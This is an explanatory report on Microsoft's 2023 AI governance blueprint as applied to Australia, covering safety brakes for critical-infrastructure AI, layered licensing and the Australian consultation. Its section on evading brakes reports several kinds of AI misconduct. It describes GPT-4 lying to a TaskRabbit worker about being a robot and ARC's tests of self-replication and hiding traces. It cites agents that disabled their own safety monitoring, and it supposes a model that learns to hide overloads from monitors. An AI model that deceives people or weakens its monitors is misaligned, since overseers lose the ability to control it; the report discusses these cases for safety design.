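# Microsoft's "Governing AI: A Blueprint for Australia" (2023)

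## What the blueprint is and the consultation it addressed

*Governing AI: A Blueprint for Australia* is a policy paper by Microsoft, the American software and cloud-computing company, about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. It is a 2023 adaptation of an American original, Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), which has the subtitle "A Blueprint for the Future" and the date 25 May 2023. Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, wrote the foreword to the American paper and presented it at an event in Washington, D.C., according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*

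Microsoft wrote the May 2023 text six months after the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced this kind of AI to a mass public. Microsoft was an interested party because it had invested in ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, in 2019 and ran OpenAI's models on its cloud service, Azure. The White House had recently met the leading AI companies and called on them for safety commitments, and Microsoft responded with several of the promises in the paper. Smith's foreword is nonetheless mostly about law. He asks how governments can bring AI under the rule of law and accepts that the necessary guardrails "should not be left to technology companies alone".

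Most of the new rules Microsoft proposes concern foundation models. A foundation model is an AI model trained on very large datasets that can be used for many tasks without being rebuilt for each. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading example in 2023. Developers previously built a separate, smaller model for each job, such as translation, and trained it on many labelled examples. A foundation model learns from roughly billions of pages of public text, and the same model can then summarise a speech, search legal files or write computer code.

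Developing such a model and deploying it require different equipment. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for them near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Deploying the model means running the finished product so that people can use it. This also requires advanced data centres, which Microsoft operates in several countries, but not the specialised machine used for development. The public uses the model through an application such as ChatGPT or Bing Chat. A business can build its own application without running the model itself, by sending prompts to the model through an API, a connection point between two programs. The distinction affects what a regulator can oversee in a country that imports its models, because a model used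 there may have been trained in Iowa.

### The May 2023 text

The paper has two parts. In Part 1 Microsoft sets out its ideas for public policy, in five points:

1. Build on new government-led AI safety frameworks.
2. Require safety brakes for AI systems that control critical infrastructure.
3. Develop a legal framework that follows the layers of the technology, with licences for the most capable models.
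4. Promote transparency, and give academics and nonprofit organisations access to AI.
5. Form public-private partnerships that use AI against the social problems that new technology brings.

The framework behind point one is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had launched it four months earlier, after a year and a half of work with government agencies, civil society groups and companies, including Microsoft. It is non-binding guidance on how an organisation can govern, map, measure and manage the risks of the AI it builds or uses. Microsoft promised to apply the framework to all its AI services over the summer of 2023. It also promised that experts independent of the product team would probe high-risk systems for faults, a practice known as red teaming, before release.

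Microsoft suggested an executive order under which federal agencies could buy AI for "critical decision systems" only from suppliers that attest that they follow the NIST framework. The term covers systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. A purchasing rule is quick to introduce because a president can impose it without new legislation, and it gives firms that want to sell to the government a reason to comply. Microsoft proposed a minimum standard, which a new NIST office might set, but described no outside audit of whether suppliers meet it. The rule also would not apply to firms that sell nothing to the government.

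Point four is partly about disclosure. Microsoft committed to publishing an annual report on how it manages AI, and to continuing to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and what that system can and cannot do. It supported a public national registry of high-risk AI systems. Each entry would explain in non-technical terms where a system is used and what measures keep it safe and respectful of rights. Amsterdam already ran a similar register for the city's algorithms. The registry is probably the most useful of these measures to an outsider, because a government could prescribe what every entry must contain, while a company chooses what goes in its own annual report. Microsoft also favoured labelling AI-generated content in important settings, which it acknowledged would require new law.

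The other half of point four is access for researchers, many of whom could not afford the computing power needed to work on large models. Microsoft backed the National AI Research Resource, a proposed American pool of computing power and data for academics, and said it would welcome its extension to allied countries, naming Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Australia was not named and would have had to join as one of the "other like-minded countries". Microsoft also promised academics more access to its own models and OpenAI's through APIs, and free or cheap AI tools for nonprofit organisations. With an API, researchers can test how a model behaves but cannot inspect its weights, the learned numbers that produce the behaviour, so the company under study still controls the terms of the study. Microsoft defends keeping the weights secret on the ground that many experts think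 it essential for security.

Point five proposes that governments, companies and non-governmental organisations work jointly on specific problems, without any legal duty to do so. Microsoft offers two precedents. After a gunman livestreamed his murder of 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, the New Zealand and French leaders brought technology companies together within two months to sign the Christchurch Call, a commitment to stop such footage from spreading. In Ukraine, companies helped defend the country's computer networks after the Russian attack of 2022, and Microsoft put its own contribution at $450 million in money and technology. The equivalent project for AI addresses deepfakes, which are fabricated video or audio of real people. Microsoft was about to attach signed metadata to the images and video its AI tools produced, so that anyone could verify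 their origin. It would use a specification from a coalition it had co-founded with Adobe, the BBC, Intel and others. The obvious weakness is that a forger can use a tool from outside the coalition, which leaves no such mark.

Part 2 describes Microsoft's internal governance. The company adopted six principles for AI in 2018, with accountability as the foundation of the rest, and set up an Office of Responsible AI in 2019. That office led the writing of an internal standard that turns the principles into instructions for engineers. Nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI in 2023. Since 2019 the company had completed about 600 reviews of sensitive uses, almost 150 of them in the previous eleven months. These are Microsoft's own figures, and they don't show how often a review stopped a product.

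### The national editions

Microsoft soon began to adapt the paper for other governments. Smith turned his ideas into a chapter of a report on AI in the European Union and covered them in a speech in Brussels on 29 June (Smith, 2023, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*). Microsoft had released an Indian edition by 24 August, when OnMSFT published *Microsoft unveils blueprint for responsible AI governance in India* (2023).

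Microsoft's *Governing AI* for India keeps the five points and much of the American wording but drops the US-specific mechanisms in point one. Instead of an executive order, it suggests that any government could write the NIST framework, "or other relevant international standards", into its purchasing rules. It adds a discussion of India's national AI strategy and of the draft standards that India was aligning with those of the International Organization for Standardization. It also appeals to India's G20 presidency and includes a new Part 3 about Indian uses of AI in health, farming, education and public services.

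Microsoft's *Governing AI* for Japan has the same three-part plan as the Indian edition and many of the same sentences. In both, Microsoft argues that an AI system certified as safe in one country should be able to qualify as safe in another, just as an aircraft needs no refit mid-flight. The example flight to New York leaves from Delhi in the Indian edition and from Tokyo in the Japanese one. More substantial changes include a foreword that discusses Japan's shrinking and ageing workforce. Microsoft also praises the Hiroshima AI Process, the talks on common AI principles that Japan launched as president of the G7, and adds to point one the Japanese government's plan to issue new AI guidelines by the end of 2023. Microsoft must have finished this edition in September or early October of that year, because it refers to a ministerial statement in September as past and a conference in October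 as upcoming.

The British edition of *Governing AI*, by contrast, reads like an introduction to AI with a policy paper attached. It opens with a foreword by Clare Barclay, the head of Microsoft UK, then explains AI for beginners and gives many examples. Smith's five points come near the end. The political occasion for the British edition was the government's decision to host the first global summit on AI safety. Microsoft's *AI in Canada* also begins with a local foreword and an explanation of AI. The foreword welcomes the AI bill then before the Canadian parliament.

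This report's account of the Australian proposals follows the May 2023 text. It is least certain where that text relies on American institutions, which Microsoft replaced in other countries. The Australian edition is easy to confuse with *A blueprint for Australia's success in the AI era* (Livesey, 2026), a much later reply by Microsoft's president for Australia and New Zealand to a speech that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave on 15 July 2026.

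### The Safe and Responsible AI consultation

One week after the date on the American paper, the Australian government began a public consultation on the same subject. Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, released two papers, including a discussion paper called *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (Husic, *Safe and responsible AI*). The discussion paper was dated 1 June 2023 and contained 20 questions, with answers due by 26 July (Cornwalls, *Mind the Gap*, 2023). The government later extended the deadline to 4 August.

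In 2019 the Australian government adopted voluntary ethics principles for AI and tested them with large businesses, including the Commonwealth Bank, Telstra and Microsoft. In its notice of the consultation, the Australian Government (2023) asked what else it should do, leaving open whether that meant voluntary tools, enforceable law or both. In the discussion paper, the Australian Government (2023) excluded the effects of AI on jobs and skills, national security, intellectual property and purely military uses, but included AI with both civilian and military uses.

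The discussion paper also included a possible draft of a risk-based approach, which would sort uses of AI by the harm they could do and attach heavier duties to the more dangerous ones. The law firm HSF (2023) observed that the draft drew heavily on the AI Act that the European Union was then debating, and that the government wanted its rules to harmonise with those of major trading partners. Foundation models fit awkwardly into such a scheme because a regulator can grade a tool with one use, such as screening job applicants, more easily than a model like GPT-4, which has thousands. The department asked how the approach should apply to such models. A legal commentary on Mondaq warned of duplicated and inconsistent duties, because many products run on the same underlying model.

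The Australian Government counted more than 500 submissions to the consultation, over a fifth of them from individuals. It also counted 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables. By November 2023 the department had published 448 of the submissions, according to HSF Kramer (2023), the same law firm under its present name. The firm had made a submission of its own. In the sample its lawyers read, most respondents supported some kind of risk-based approach, and many wanted the government to strengthen existing laws and add narrow new ones where those fell short. National Australia Bank accepted AI-specific rules only where they closed a gap. ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, asked who would assign the risk ratings, since some parties would gain by understating the danger.

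Respondents disagreed even on definitions, and the summary mentions Microsoft's submission on this point. HSF Kramer reported that Microsoft wanted the government to define foundation models more specifically, as a narrow class of AI models that developers do not deploy directly to users. The request is consistent with the May 2023 text, in which users reach a model only through an application. A narrow definition would exclude ordinary AI models from any duties aimed at foundation models, and the point about users would direct attention to companies that build applications, including Microsoft. The distinction between models and applications is less clear than the definition implies, because ChatGPT counts as an application, yet a person typing into it is dealing with little besides the model.

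HSF Kramer's summary does not mention the Australian edition, so it does not show whether Microsoft filed the paper as part of its submission or released it separately. It also gives no evidence that Microsoft pressed the Australian government for licensing, as it had pressed the US government. The lawyers attributed the licensing recommendation to OpenAI, which urged Australia to develop registration and licensing requirements for future generations of foundation models.

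The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation that works on responsible AI, objected that the discussion paper's draft approach neither acknowledged nor addressed the new risks to public safety from the most capable "frontier" models, a gap that such licences would fill. It also thought the risk-based method would not achieve its main purpose, because the controls would not match the particular risks of each application.

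## Safety brakes for AI that controls critical infrastructure

The blueprint's second point concerns AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water supply, emergency response and city traffic. Microsoft proposed that governments require such AI to have a safety brake, a built-in way to detect unintended behaviour and disengage or shut down the system so that people stay in control.

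A safety brake does more than a general shutdown switch, which stops the whole system and depends on somebody noticing the problem and deciding to press it. The brake includes the monitoring that detects the problem, and it can disengage the AI, taking away its control of the equipment while the equipment keeps running. Product testers estimate before release how a system will behave, and the brake acts when the system does something in operation that they did not foresee.

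Microsoft compares safety brakes for AI to the lift brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in New York in 1854, when he cut the cable above a crowd and the brake caught the falling car. The analogy fails because an AI system that learns or plans, unlike a lift, might behave differently because it has a brake.

### The four steps

The first step is for the government to define which AI systems need a brake. In the United States the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies critical infrastructure, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) divides it into 16 sectors. A list of sectors is too broad for this purpose, because a power company also uses AI to draft emails. Microsoft therefore offered four criteria as a starting point for discussion. They pick out AI systems that:

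- take decisions or actions affecting large networked systems;
- process or direct physical inputs and outputs;
- operate with full or partial autonomy; and
- pose a significant risk of large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm.

In the second step, developers would have to build the brake into the system. Microsoft did not specify the mechanism, since it would vary between systems, but wanted brakes at several levels of each one. The blueprint is inconsistent about who has this duty, assigning it to operators in Smith's foreword and to developers in the detailed proposal. A workable law would probably need duties on both, because developers can change the system itself and operators know the network it will control. The European Union was leaning towards developers. Smith noted in June 2023 that developers of high-risk AI there would become responsible for warranting that the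 necessary safety measures were in place.

The third step is for operators to test and monitor the system in the setting where they plan to use it, because a model that performs well in general may fail on a particular network. Microsoft wanted it to be "provable" that people remain in control at all times, but testing cannot prove this. A test shows only that the brake worked in the cases tried, and engineers have no general method of proving how a large neural network will behave in other cases.

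Finally, the AI system would run only in licensed data centres. To get a licence, an operator would have to provide a second, separate way to intervene in case the brake in the application fails, and meet other conditions such as cybersecurity. Microsoft said the data centre need not belong to a large cloud company like itself, and that a power or water company could get a licence for its own. The rule would still create demand for licensed data centres, and Microsoft would be well placed to supply them.

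### An electricity distributor with two AI systems

Suppose an Australian electricity distributor, which runs a region's poles and wires, uses two AI systems. One reads sensors across the network and opens and closes switches to move load between feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to the streets. The other answers customers' questions about bills and outages.

| Criterion | Load-switching system | Customer system |
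|---|---|---|
| Affects a large networked system | Yes. One command can reroute power for thousands of homes. | No. It has no connection to the switches. |
| Physical inputs or outputs | Yes. It reads sensors and moves switches. | No. It receives and produces text. |
| Autonomy | Yes. It acts without waiting for approval. | Yes. It replies without waiting for approval. |
| Risk of large-scale harm | Yes. An error could black out suburbs or damage equipment. | Low. A wrong answer usually affects one customer. |

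The load-switching system meets all four criteria, while the customer service system meets only one. Microsoft did not say whether a system must meet all of them, but it named customer service agents as an example of low-risk AI, so autonomy alone cannot be enough to make a system high-risk.

An AI system can come to need safety brakes even if its model stays the same. If an electricity distributor lets its customer system turn down the water heaters of households that have agreed to it, a single faulty instruction sent to 50,000 homes could disturb the network. Operators would therefore have to reassess a system whenever they connect it to something new.

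A system that only recommends switching, and leaves the decision to a person, is harder to classify. It reads physical inputs and influences a large network, but it may not count as autonomous. If staff approve every recommendation by habit, the risk is close to that of a system that acts alone. Such advisory uses are common among the examples in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a voluntary guide to using AI in the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies.

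Suppose that on a hot evening a sensor sticks and reports a light load on a feeder that is near its limit. The load-switching system then moves more load onto that feeder. The first layer of protection is the brake in the application. A monitor compares the sensor's reading with an independent measurement at the substation and disengages the AI because the two differ. The switches stay where they are, older rule-based automation takes over, and an alarm alerts the control room.

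This layer could fail if, for example, the monitor relied on the same faulty sensor. The data centre's operator could then block the AI's commands or halt the model. But the data centre's staff see computing traffic, not the state of the feeder, so they could not tell a harmful command from any other. Microsoft does not explain how they would know when to act. They would need a call from the control room or their own measurements from the grid. If nobody stopped the AI, the feeder's ordinary protective equipment would eventually disconnect the overloaded line, and the homes on it would lose power.

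The licensing step also creates a security problem. A remote data centre needs a route for commands into the grid's control network, and an attacker could use the same route. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the control network without giving outside systems persistent access to it. Some controllers run small AI models on the device itself, which may be in a substation rather than a data centre. A distributor could avoid the remote link by getting its own facility licensed, but the second layer would then be less independent because the same company would run both layers.

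### When switching off would cut supply

A brake needs a safe state in which the equipment can remain without causing harm. A lift is safe when it stands still. An electricity grid has no equivalent, because supply must always match demand. If the distributor's brake opened every switch that the AI controls, it would cause a blackout. Leaving the switches as they are is better, but only for a while, because rising demand may eventually overload a line. Microsoft's comparison with collision-avoidance systems on aircraft fits the grid better than its comparison with lifts, because those systems leave the safety-critical decisions to pilots, who keep flying the plane.

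A safety brake must hand control to something other than the AI. CISA advises operators to keep failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, to set thresholds for making that switch, and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI. This advice is more useful to an engineer than Microsoft's requirement to "disengage or deactivate", because it covers what happens after the AI is switched off.

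A fallback is expensive to maintain. The distributor has to keep the older automation working and employ people who can run the network by hand, and CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose those skills. A fallback also becomes harder to provide as the AI improves. If the AI runs feeders closer to their limits than a person could manage, the control room cannot take over where the AI stopped. The distributor would have to restrict the AI to running the network in ways the fallback could handle, and so give up some of the savings.

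A brake that is too sensitive can interrupt supply and distract operators with false alarms, which makes further mistakes more likely. Reacting too slowly is also dangerous because, as CISA cautions, problems with AI in direct control can escalate before operators are aware of them. In a fast process, the handover has to be automatic. People then exercise control only by setting the limits in advance, which is weaker than the control "at all times" that Microsoft described.

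### The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018

Australia already regulates critical infrastructure, under a law that applies to 11 sectors. According to CISC's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI)*, a guide from the government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, these are:

- energy, water and sewerage, and transport;
- communications, data storage or processing, and space technology;
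- healthcare and medical, and food and grocery;
- financial services and markets, the defence industry, and higher education and research.

The Act does not treat emergency services as a separate sector, although emergency response is one of Microsoft's main examples. If the Australian government used the Act to define which AI systems need brakes, it would have to add emergency response.

The duties apply to an asset's owners and operators and, according to CISC's *Regulatory obligations*, to certain investors, including those with a stake of at least 10%. Depending on the asset, they must supply information to a government register, report cyber incidents that affect essential services, and maintain a written risk management program. The government can also require incident response plans, cyber exercises, vulnerability assessments and system information for assets it deems "systems of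 national significance". It can assist after a cyber incident that would seriously harm the country's prosperity, security or defence.

The risk management program comes closest to a brake requirement. McCullough Robertson's *New positive security obligations for owners of critical infrastructure* (2023) lists electricity among the asset classes that need one. The program must address material risks to the asset's availability, integrity or reliability. An explanatory statement on the Federal Register of Legislation (2023) describes an "all-hazards" duty to identify each hazard that poses a material risk and minimise that risk. An electricity distributor should therefore already consider what happens if its load-switching AI fails. But it can choose its own remedy, which might be only staff training or a clause in the supplier's contract.

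A brake requirement would prescribe the remedy, make the operator test it, and extend the law to the developer. Nicholls, in *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review*, called the Act's lack of explicit coverage of AI services a critical gap. The Act covers some data centres, and a distributor must notify an outside provider that stores or processes its business-critical data. Notification makes the provider aware that it may have obligations, but does not give it a way to stop a faulty AI system. The duty to report cyber incidents might not apply to the stuck sensor either, since nobody attacked the network.

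The government may soon rewrite parts of the Act. Jill Slay, who reviewed it for the government, called for major legislative change in a report released in March 2026, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Independent review of the SOCI Act*. The law firm told boards to expect a move from compliance on paper to evidence that their protections work. Regular tests of a safety brake would supply such evidence. The Department of Home Affairs has since sought views on changes through its *Consultation on proposed amendments*. The simplest way to introduce brakes is probably to add them to the risk management rules for operators, but a duty on developers would need a wider change.

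### Whether a capable AI system could evade its brake

Microsoft itself raised the main objection to safety brakes, that an AI system more capable than people might override its brake, or predict how operators will respond and work around them. In May 2023, it replied by citing the Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft reported that neither model was capable enough to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down.

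OpenAI described the GPT-4 tests in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers wanted to know whether this system, given a little money and a cloud computer, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and become more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a chosen person, installing another language model on a new server and hiding its traces. GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But it deceived a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit whom it had asked to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

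Microsoft called this testing rigorous, but OpenAI called the experiments preliminary. ARC could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further for the tasks, and did not have the final version, which was better at solving problems in some cases. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require ARC to fine-tune the model and test the final version. The tests also did not involve a brake on industrial equipment. They were weak support for Microsoft's reply even in 2023, and they did not cover the far more capable models of 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents running on OpenAI's models weakened safety monitoring during routine coding work, so engineers cannot assume that a capable AI system will not interfere with its brake.

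The objection is stronger for some systems than for others. The distributor's load-switching system may be a narrow model that outputs only switch positions and cannot alter the brake's software. But if engineers retrain it on records that count every brake activation as a failure, it may still learn to shift load onto feeders that the monitor measures poorly, so that overloads continue without setting off the alarms.

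A general-purpose agent with access to the control room's software is more dangerous, because it could change the monitor's settings or mislead the staff. The best defence is to put the brake on separate hardware, with fixed limits and no connection through which the AI could change them. Microsoft asked for separation only in the second layer, at the data centre, but the first layer needs it equally. Operators can also keep such agents out of the role altogether. CISA advises that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. For more capable future systems, Microsoft proposed evaluating and licensing the models themselves.

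## Dividing legal duties by layer and licensing the most capable models

The blueprint's third point divides legal duties among the companies that build, host and use AI, and includes a proposal to license highly capable models. Microsoft argued that the law should follow the structure of the technology, because each company can manage only the part of an AI system that it controls. It placed duties at three layers: applications, models, and the data centres that run them.

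Microsoft thought existing law was mostly enough at the application layer, provided that regulators and courts learned how to apply it to AI. For the two layers below, it wanted new law and a new regulator to license highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Most models would need no licence. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that September, Smith (2023) said that models built for a single task, such as translating text, did not require new legislation.

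The Gradient Institute's submission to the Australian consultation, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023), similarly separated the risks of using AI in a particular application from the risks of developing it. A face recognition system can misidentify people, for example, but it cannot give anyone a wrong explanation of a blood test. A frontier model might help someone make a chemical weapon, and every product that runs on the model would have that ability too. The institute therefore wanted existing law to cover applications and new law to cover the development of frontier models. The institute does not sell cloud computing, so its support is useful evidence for Microsoft's scheme.

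### An Australian bank's lending tool

Suppose an Australian bank builds a tool that reads loan applications and recommends which to approve. The tool sends each application to a highly capable model, which one company developed and a separate cloud company hosts. Under Microsoft's scheme, a different company would answer for each of these problems:

| Problem | Who answers | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
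| The tool favours men over women with the same finances | The bank | Existing discrimination law |
| The model can help a criminal attack computer networks | The model developer | Model licence |
| An intruder copies the model's weights from the host's servers | The cloud company | Data-centre licence |

Microsoft used mortgage lending as an example of discrimination. The law already forbids banks to discriminate by race or gender, and this applies equally when they use AI. A bank cannot defend itself in court by blaming the AI. The bank is also well placed to detect discrimination, because it can run pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results, while the developer may not know that anyone is using the model for lending. National Australia Bank similarly thought that existing privacy law and financial services regulation could address the emerging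 risks in its sector, HSF Kramer reported.

But the bank may be unable to fix the problems it finds. The ADM+S research centre pointed out that a model's developer may be the only company able to fix some problems, such as bias (Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues, 2023, *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*). The bank can change its instructions to the model or stop using it, but cannot retrain it. Unless its contract gives it a claim against the developer, the bank bears the liability for a fault that the developer has to correct.

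A rejected applicant could also struggle to enforce the law. Weatherall and colleagues explained that people had to take federal discrimination complaints first to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which mainly mediated individual complaints and could not start cases itself. Mediation might get one applicant a loan without revealing that the tool had treated thousands of others the same way. Proof is also difficult, because a model can give a harmful answer once and never repeat it. The centre therefore wanted class actions and a right for advocacy groups to sue. Microsoft's confidence in existing law depends on such reforms, which its blueprint did not propose.

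Microsoft's division works better for the dangerous capability. The bank tests its tool only on loans, so it would not discover that the same model can plan an attack on a computer network. The developer can test for this ability before release, and a licence would require it to do so.

The cloud company is mainly responsible for the stolen weights in this example, because the intruder took them from its servers. If the intruder had taken them from the developer's offices, the developer would be responsible under the security conditions of its model licence. Microsoft also wanted the two companies and the regulator to share intelligence about threats. But a licence determines only who answers to the regulator, and Microsoft proposed no rule on who compensates the victims if a thief uses the model to commit fraud.

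Dividing duties by layer will also leave some problems uncovered. Weatherall and colleagues warned that no single company in the chain has enough information to deal with all the risks of the largest models. If ten banks using the same model each notice a slight bias, only someone who sees all ten reports can tell that the model is the cause. Microsoft wanted licensees to share information with their regulator, but banks would not be licensees. An Australian scheme would need to give banks and other users a way to report such problems to the developer or the regulator.

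### The model licence

Microsoft endorsed a call for licensing that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had made to the US Congress a week earlier. OpenAI later recommended that Australia develop licensing for future models too. The licence would apply to a developer throughout the life of a model:

1. The developer notifies the regulator before a large training run.
2. It assesses the risks, looking especially for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities.
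3. Its own staff and outside experts test the model extensively before release, with several checkpoints along the way.
4. It controls deployment according to the risk that remains and how well users, regulators and others can manage that risk.
5. It monitors the model after release to check that the guardrails work and people remain in control.

Under the fourth step, for example, a developer might first offer a model only to approved security researchers, because they can use its hacking skills to repair software. The fifth step is necessary because tests don't catch everything. Microsoft admitted that it had sometimes learned the limits of a model's abilities only through a controlled release to users.

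The blueprint is unclear about when the regulator could refuse a licence. In one place Microsoft describes a licence to "develop or deploy" a model, but its diagram of the scheme shows safety requirements before release, followed by a licence for deployment. If the licence covers only deployment, the regulator would know about a risky training run but could not stop it. Someone could then steal the finished model even if the regulator never allowed its release.

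Microsoft also did not say how much evidence of safety a developer would need. McCalman and colleagues wanted developers to show that their models pose no danger to public safety, as drug companies must do for medicines. But they also argued that nobody can be sure of finding every dangerous capability before deployment. Taken literally, the two positions would prevent the release of any frontier model. A regulator would have to decide which tests are good enough and accept some remaining risk, as medicines regulators do.

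Licensing has one clear advantage over the existing law on applications. Weatherall and colleagues argued that a duty to reduce risk achieves little unless companies face consequences for ignoring it. A licensing authority can withhold or withdraw permission before anyone suffers harm, so enforcement does not depend on a victim who can afford to sue.

### From a compute threshold to a capability threshold

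A licensing law has to define which models need a licence. Microsoft proposes starting with a compute threshold, which selects models by the amount of computation used to train them, but does not suggest a number.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer plans to train a model on 50,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is:

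50,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (5.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶

The developer knows before training starts that the model needs a licence. A regulator can check the figure against the data centre's records without having to judge what the model can do.

Compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. If a rival finds a training method that is twice as efficient, it can build an equally capable model with about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations and avoid the licence. Microsoft expected such improvements to make the threshold unreliable, so it wanted to move "in short order" to one based on capabilities that matter for safety and security, or that represent breakthroughs people need to understand before going further.

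Microsoft (2024) later gave a more specific example in comments to a US government agency. If a model could help people produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the model or the computers running it could require a licence. The relevant agency, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear risks, would define that capability.

But a capability threshold cannot fully replace a compute threshold, because developers cannot measure what a model can do until it is at least partly trained. McCalman and colleagues stressed that new capabilities can emerge suddenly and unpredictably as developers use more computation. It is better to keep both thresholds, using compute to determine who must notify the regulator and test their models, and capability to determine which models need a licence for release. The regulator would also need the power to call in a model that falls below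 the compute threshold but performs unusually well.

### Data-centre licences and KY3C

Microsoft thought the regulator could not enforce model licences without also licensing data centres. Developers can write software almost anywhere, but a data centre large enough to train a highly capable model is much harder to hide. To get a licence, the data centre's operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly comply with export controls.

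The operator would then have continuing duties to protect the models it hosts from attack and, for critical infrastructure, to provide the second safety brake. It might also have to report any use of computing power that looks like a large training run. The regulator could compare these reports with the notices from developers and investigate any undeclared run.

Some of these duties come from a principle in banking called "know your customer". Banks must verify who their customers are, assess the risk each one poses and monitor transactions for signs of crime. Microsoft extended this to AI under the name KY3C, which stands for three duties:

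- **Know your cloud.** The developer of a highly capable model must use a licensed data centre, either its own or another company's.
- **Know your customer.** For sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with a customer must know who that customer is. Depending on the case, this could be the cloud company, the developer or the provider of an application.
- **Know your content.** The public should be able to tell when AI has produced or altered an image, video or recording.

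In the lending example, the developer would check that its host has a licence, and the host would check that its customer really is the bank. The bank would label any AI-generated video in its advertising.

Checking the bank's identity is easy, but monitoring its use of the model is harder. Banks can spot a suspicious payment from its size and destination, while a cloud company might have to read the prompts, which in this case contain borrowers' financial records. Smith acknowledged that lawmakers would have to balance crime prevention against privacy and freedom of expression. Microsoft also left open which company should collect and keep the customer data, so a developer and a cloud company could each assume that the other had done the check.

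### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* on the day of the launch that some critics feared large companies would use licences to keep out competitors. Microsoft had an interest in licensing because it was likely to supply licensed data centres, and it offered to help governments set the threshold, write the licence conditions and enforce the regime.

Microsoft replies that other operators could qualify for licences. Developers could choose from several licensed suppliers, or build their own data centres if they met the standards. Microsoft also says that licensing should apply only to a small number of frontier models.

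This reply is fairly convincing for models. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to test it, so the licence would add little to the existing barrier. The reply is weaker for data centres. A small Australian hosting company might be able to run a finished model for the bank but not train one. If it had to pay for the same security and compliance systems as Microsoft, it would have to spread the cost over far fewer customers and might leave the market. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting lighter conditions for hosts that run only lower-risk models, although any company hosting the weights of a highly capable model needs strong security, whatever its size.

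The concern about concentration also appears in the Australian submissions. McCalman and colleagues supported standards and possible national licensing, but warned that rules that stifle competition would entrench the leading laboratories' advantage. Weatherall and colleagues noted that the first companies to build large models already gain from their users' prompts, which they can use to improve later versions.

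Licensing may still be a good idea even though Microsoft has an interest in it. Not all incumbents took the same position. In a paper published the same week, Google preferred to have existing regulators update their rules and did not call for a new agency. But a government should not rely on licence applicants to write the conditions. Australia would need its own technical experts, which both the Gradient Institute and Microsoft recommended for regulators.

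### Openly released models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, modify and run the models. This practice is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's scheme. Kahn observed that developers of open models were unlikely to be able to meet the customer checks, because anyone can use the models for almost anything. These developers also cannot restrict their models to licensed data centres. Microsoft noted in 2024 that developers cannot monitor or prevent misuse after they release the weights.

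A strict licence would therefore amount to a ban on openly releasing highly capable models. Microsoft did not say this in the blueprint. Smith told the Senate that lawmakers should consider the effect on open-source models and keep supporting their development, but he did not explain how.

Microsoft's 2024 comments offer a partial solution. For most open models, Microsoft recommended voluntary guidance and an assessment of marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools. Only the most serious capabilities, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, would justify requiring a licence, regardless of how the developer distributed the model. This would preserve many of the benefits of open models, which researchers can study and improve without the developer's permission. But it relies heavily on testing models before release, because a developer cannot recall published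 weights if somebody later discovers a dangerous capability.

With an open model, the bank in the example could download the weights and run the lending tool on its own computers. No outside host would then check the bank's identity or guard the model, and the bank would take on most of the responsibility that Microsoft's scheme divides among three companies.

Data-centre licences have a related gap. A developer who spread training across enough small facilities might avoid both the licence and the reports of large training runs. Kahn described a startup called Together that had proposed training large models on unused computing capacity, including people's laptops. Slow connections between machines make such training difficult for frontier models, but a regulator could not assume it will stay difficult.

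### What an Australian licence could reach

The developer in the bank example is probably American. If it trains its model in Iowa, an Australian regulator has no practical way to inspect or stop the training run. ATSE, the academy representing Australian technologists and engineers, wanted Australia's rules to cover systems under development and systems that store data offshore. But Australia could enforce such rules only against companies with some presence in the country.

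An Australian licence could still govern deployment by applying to data centres in Australia that host highly capable models and to foreign developers that sell access to Australian customers. If the model runs overseas and the developer has no Australian office, the law could instead forbid Australian customers, such as banks, to use an unlicensed model. None of these rules would protect Australians from a criminal abroad who uses the same model to attack them.

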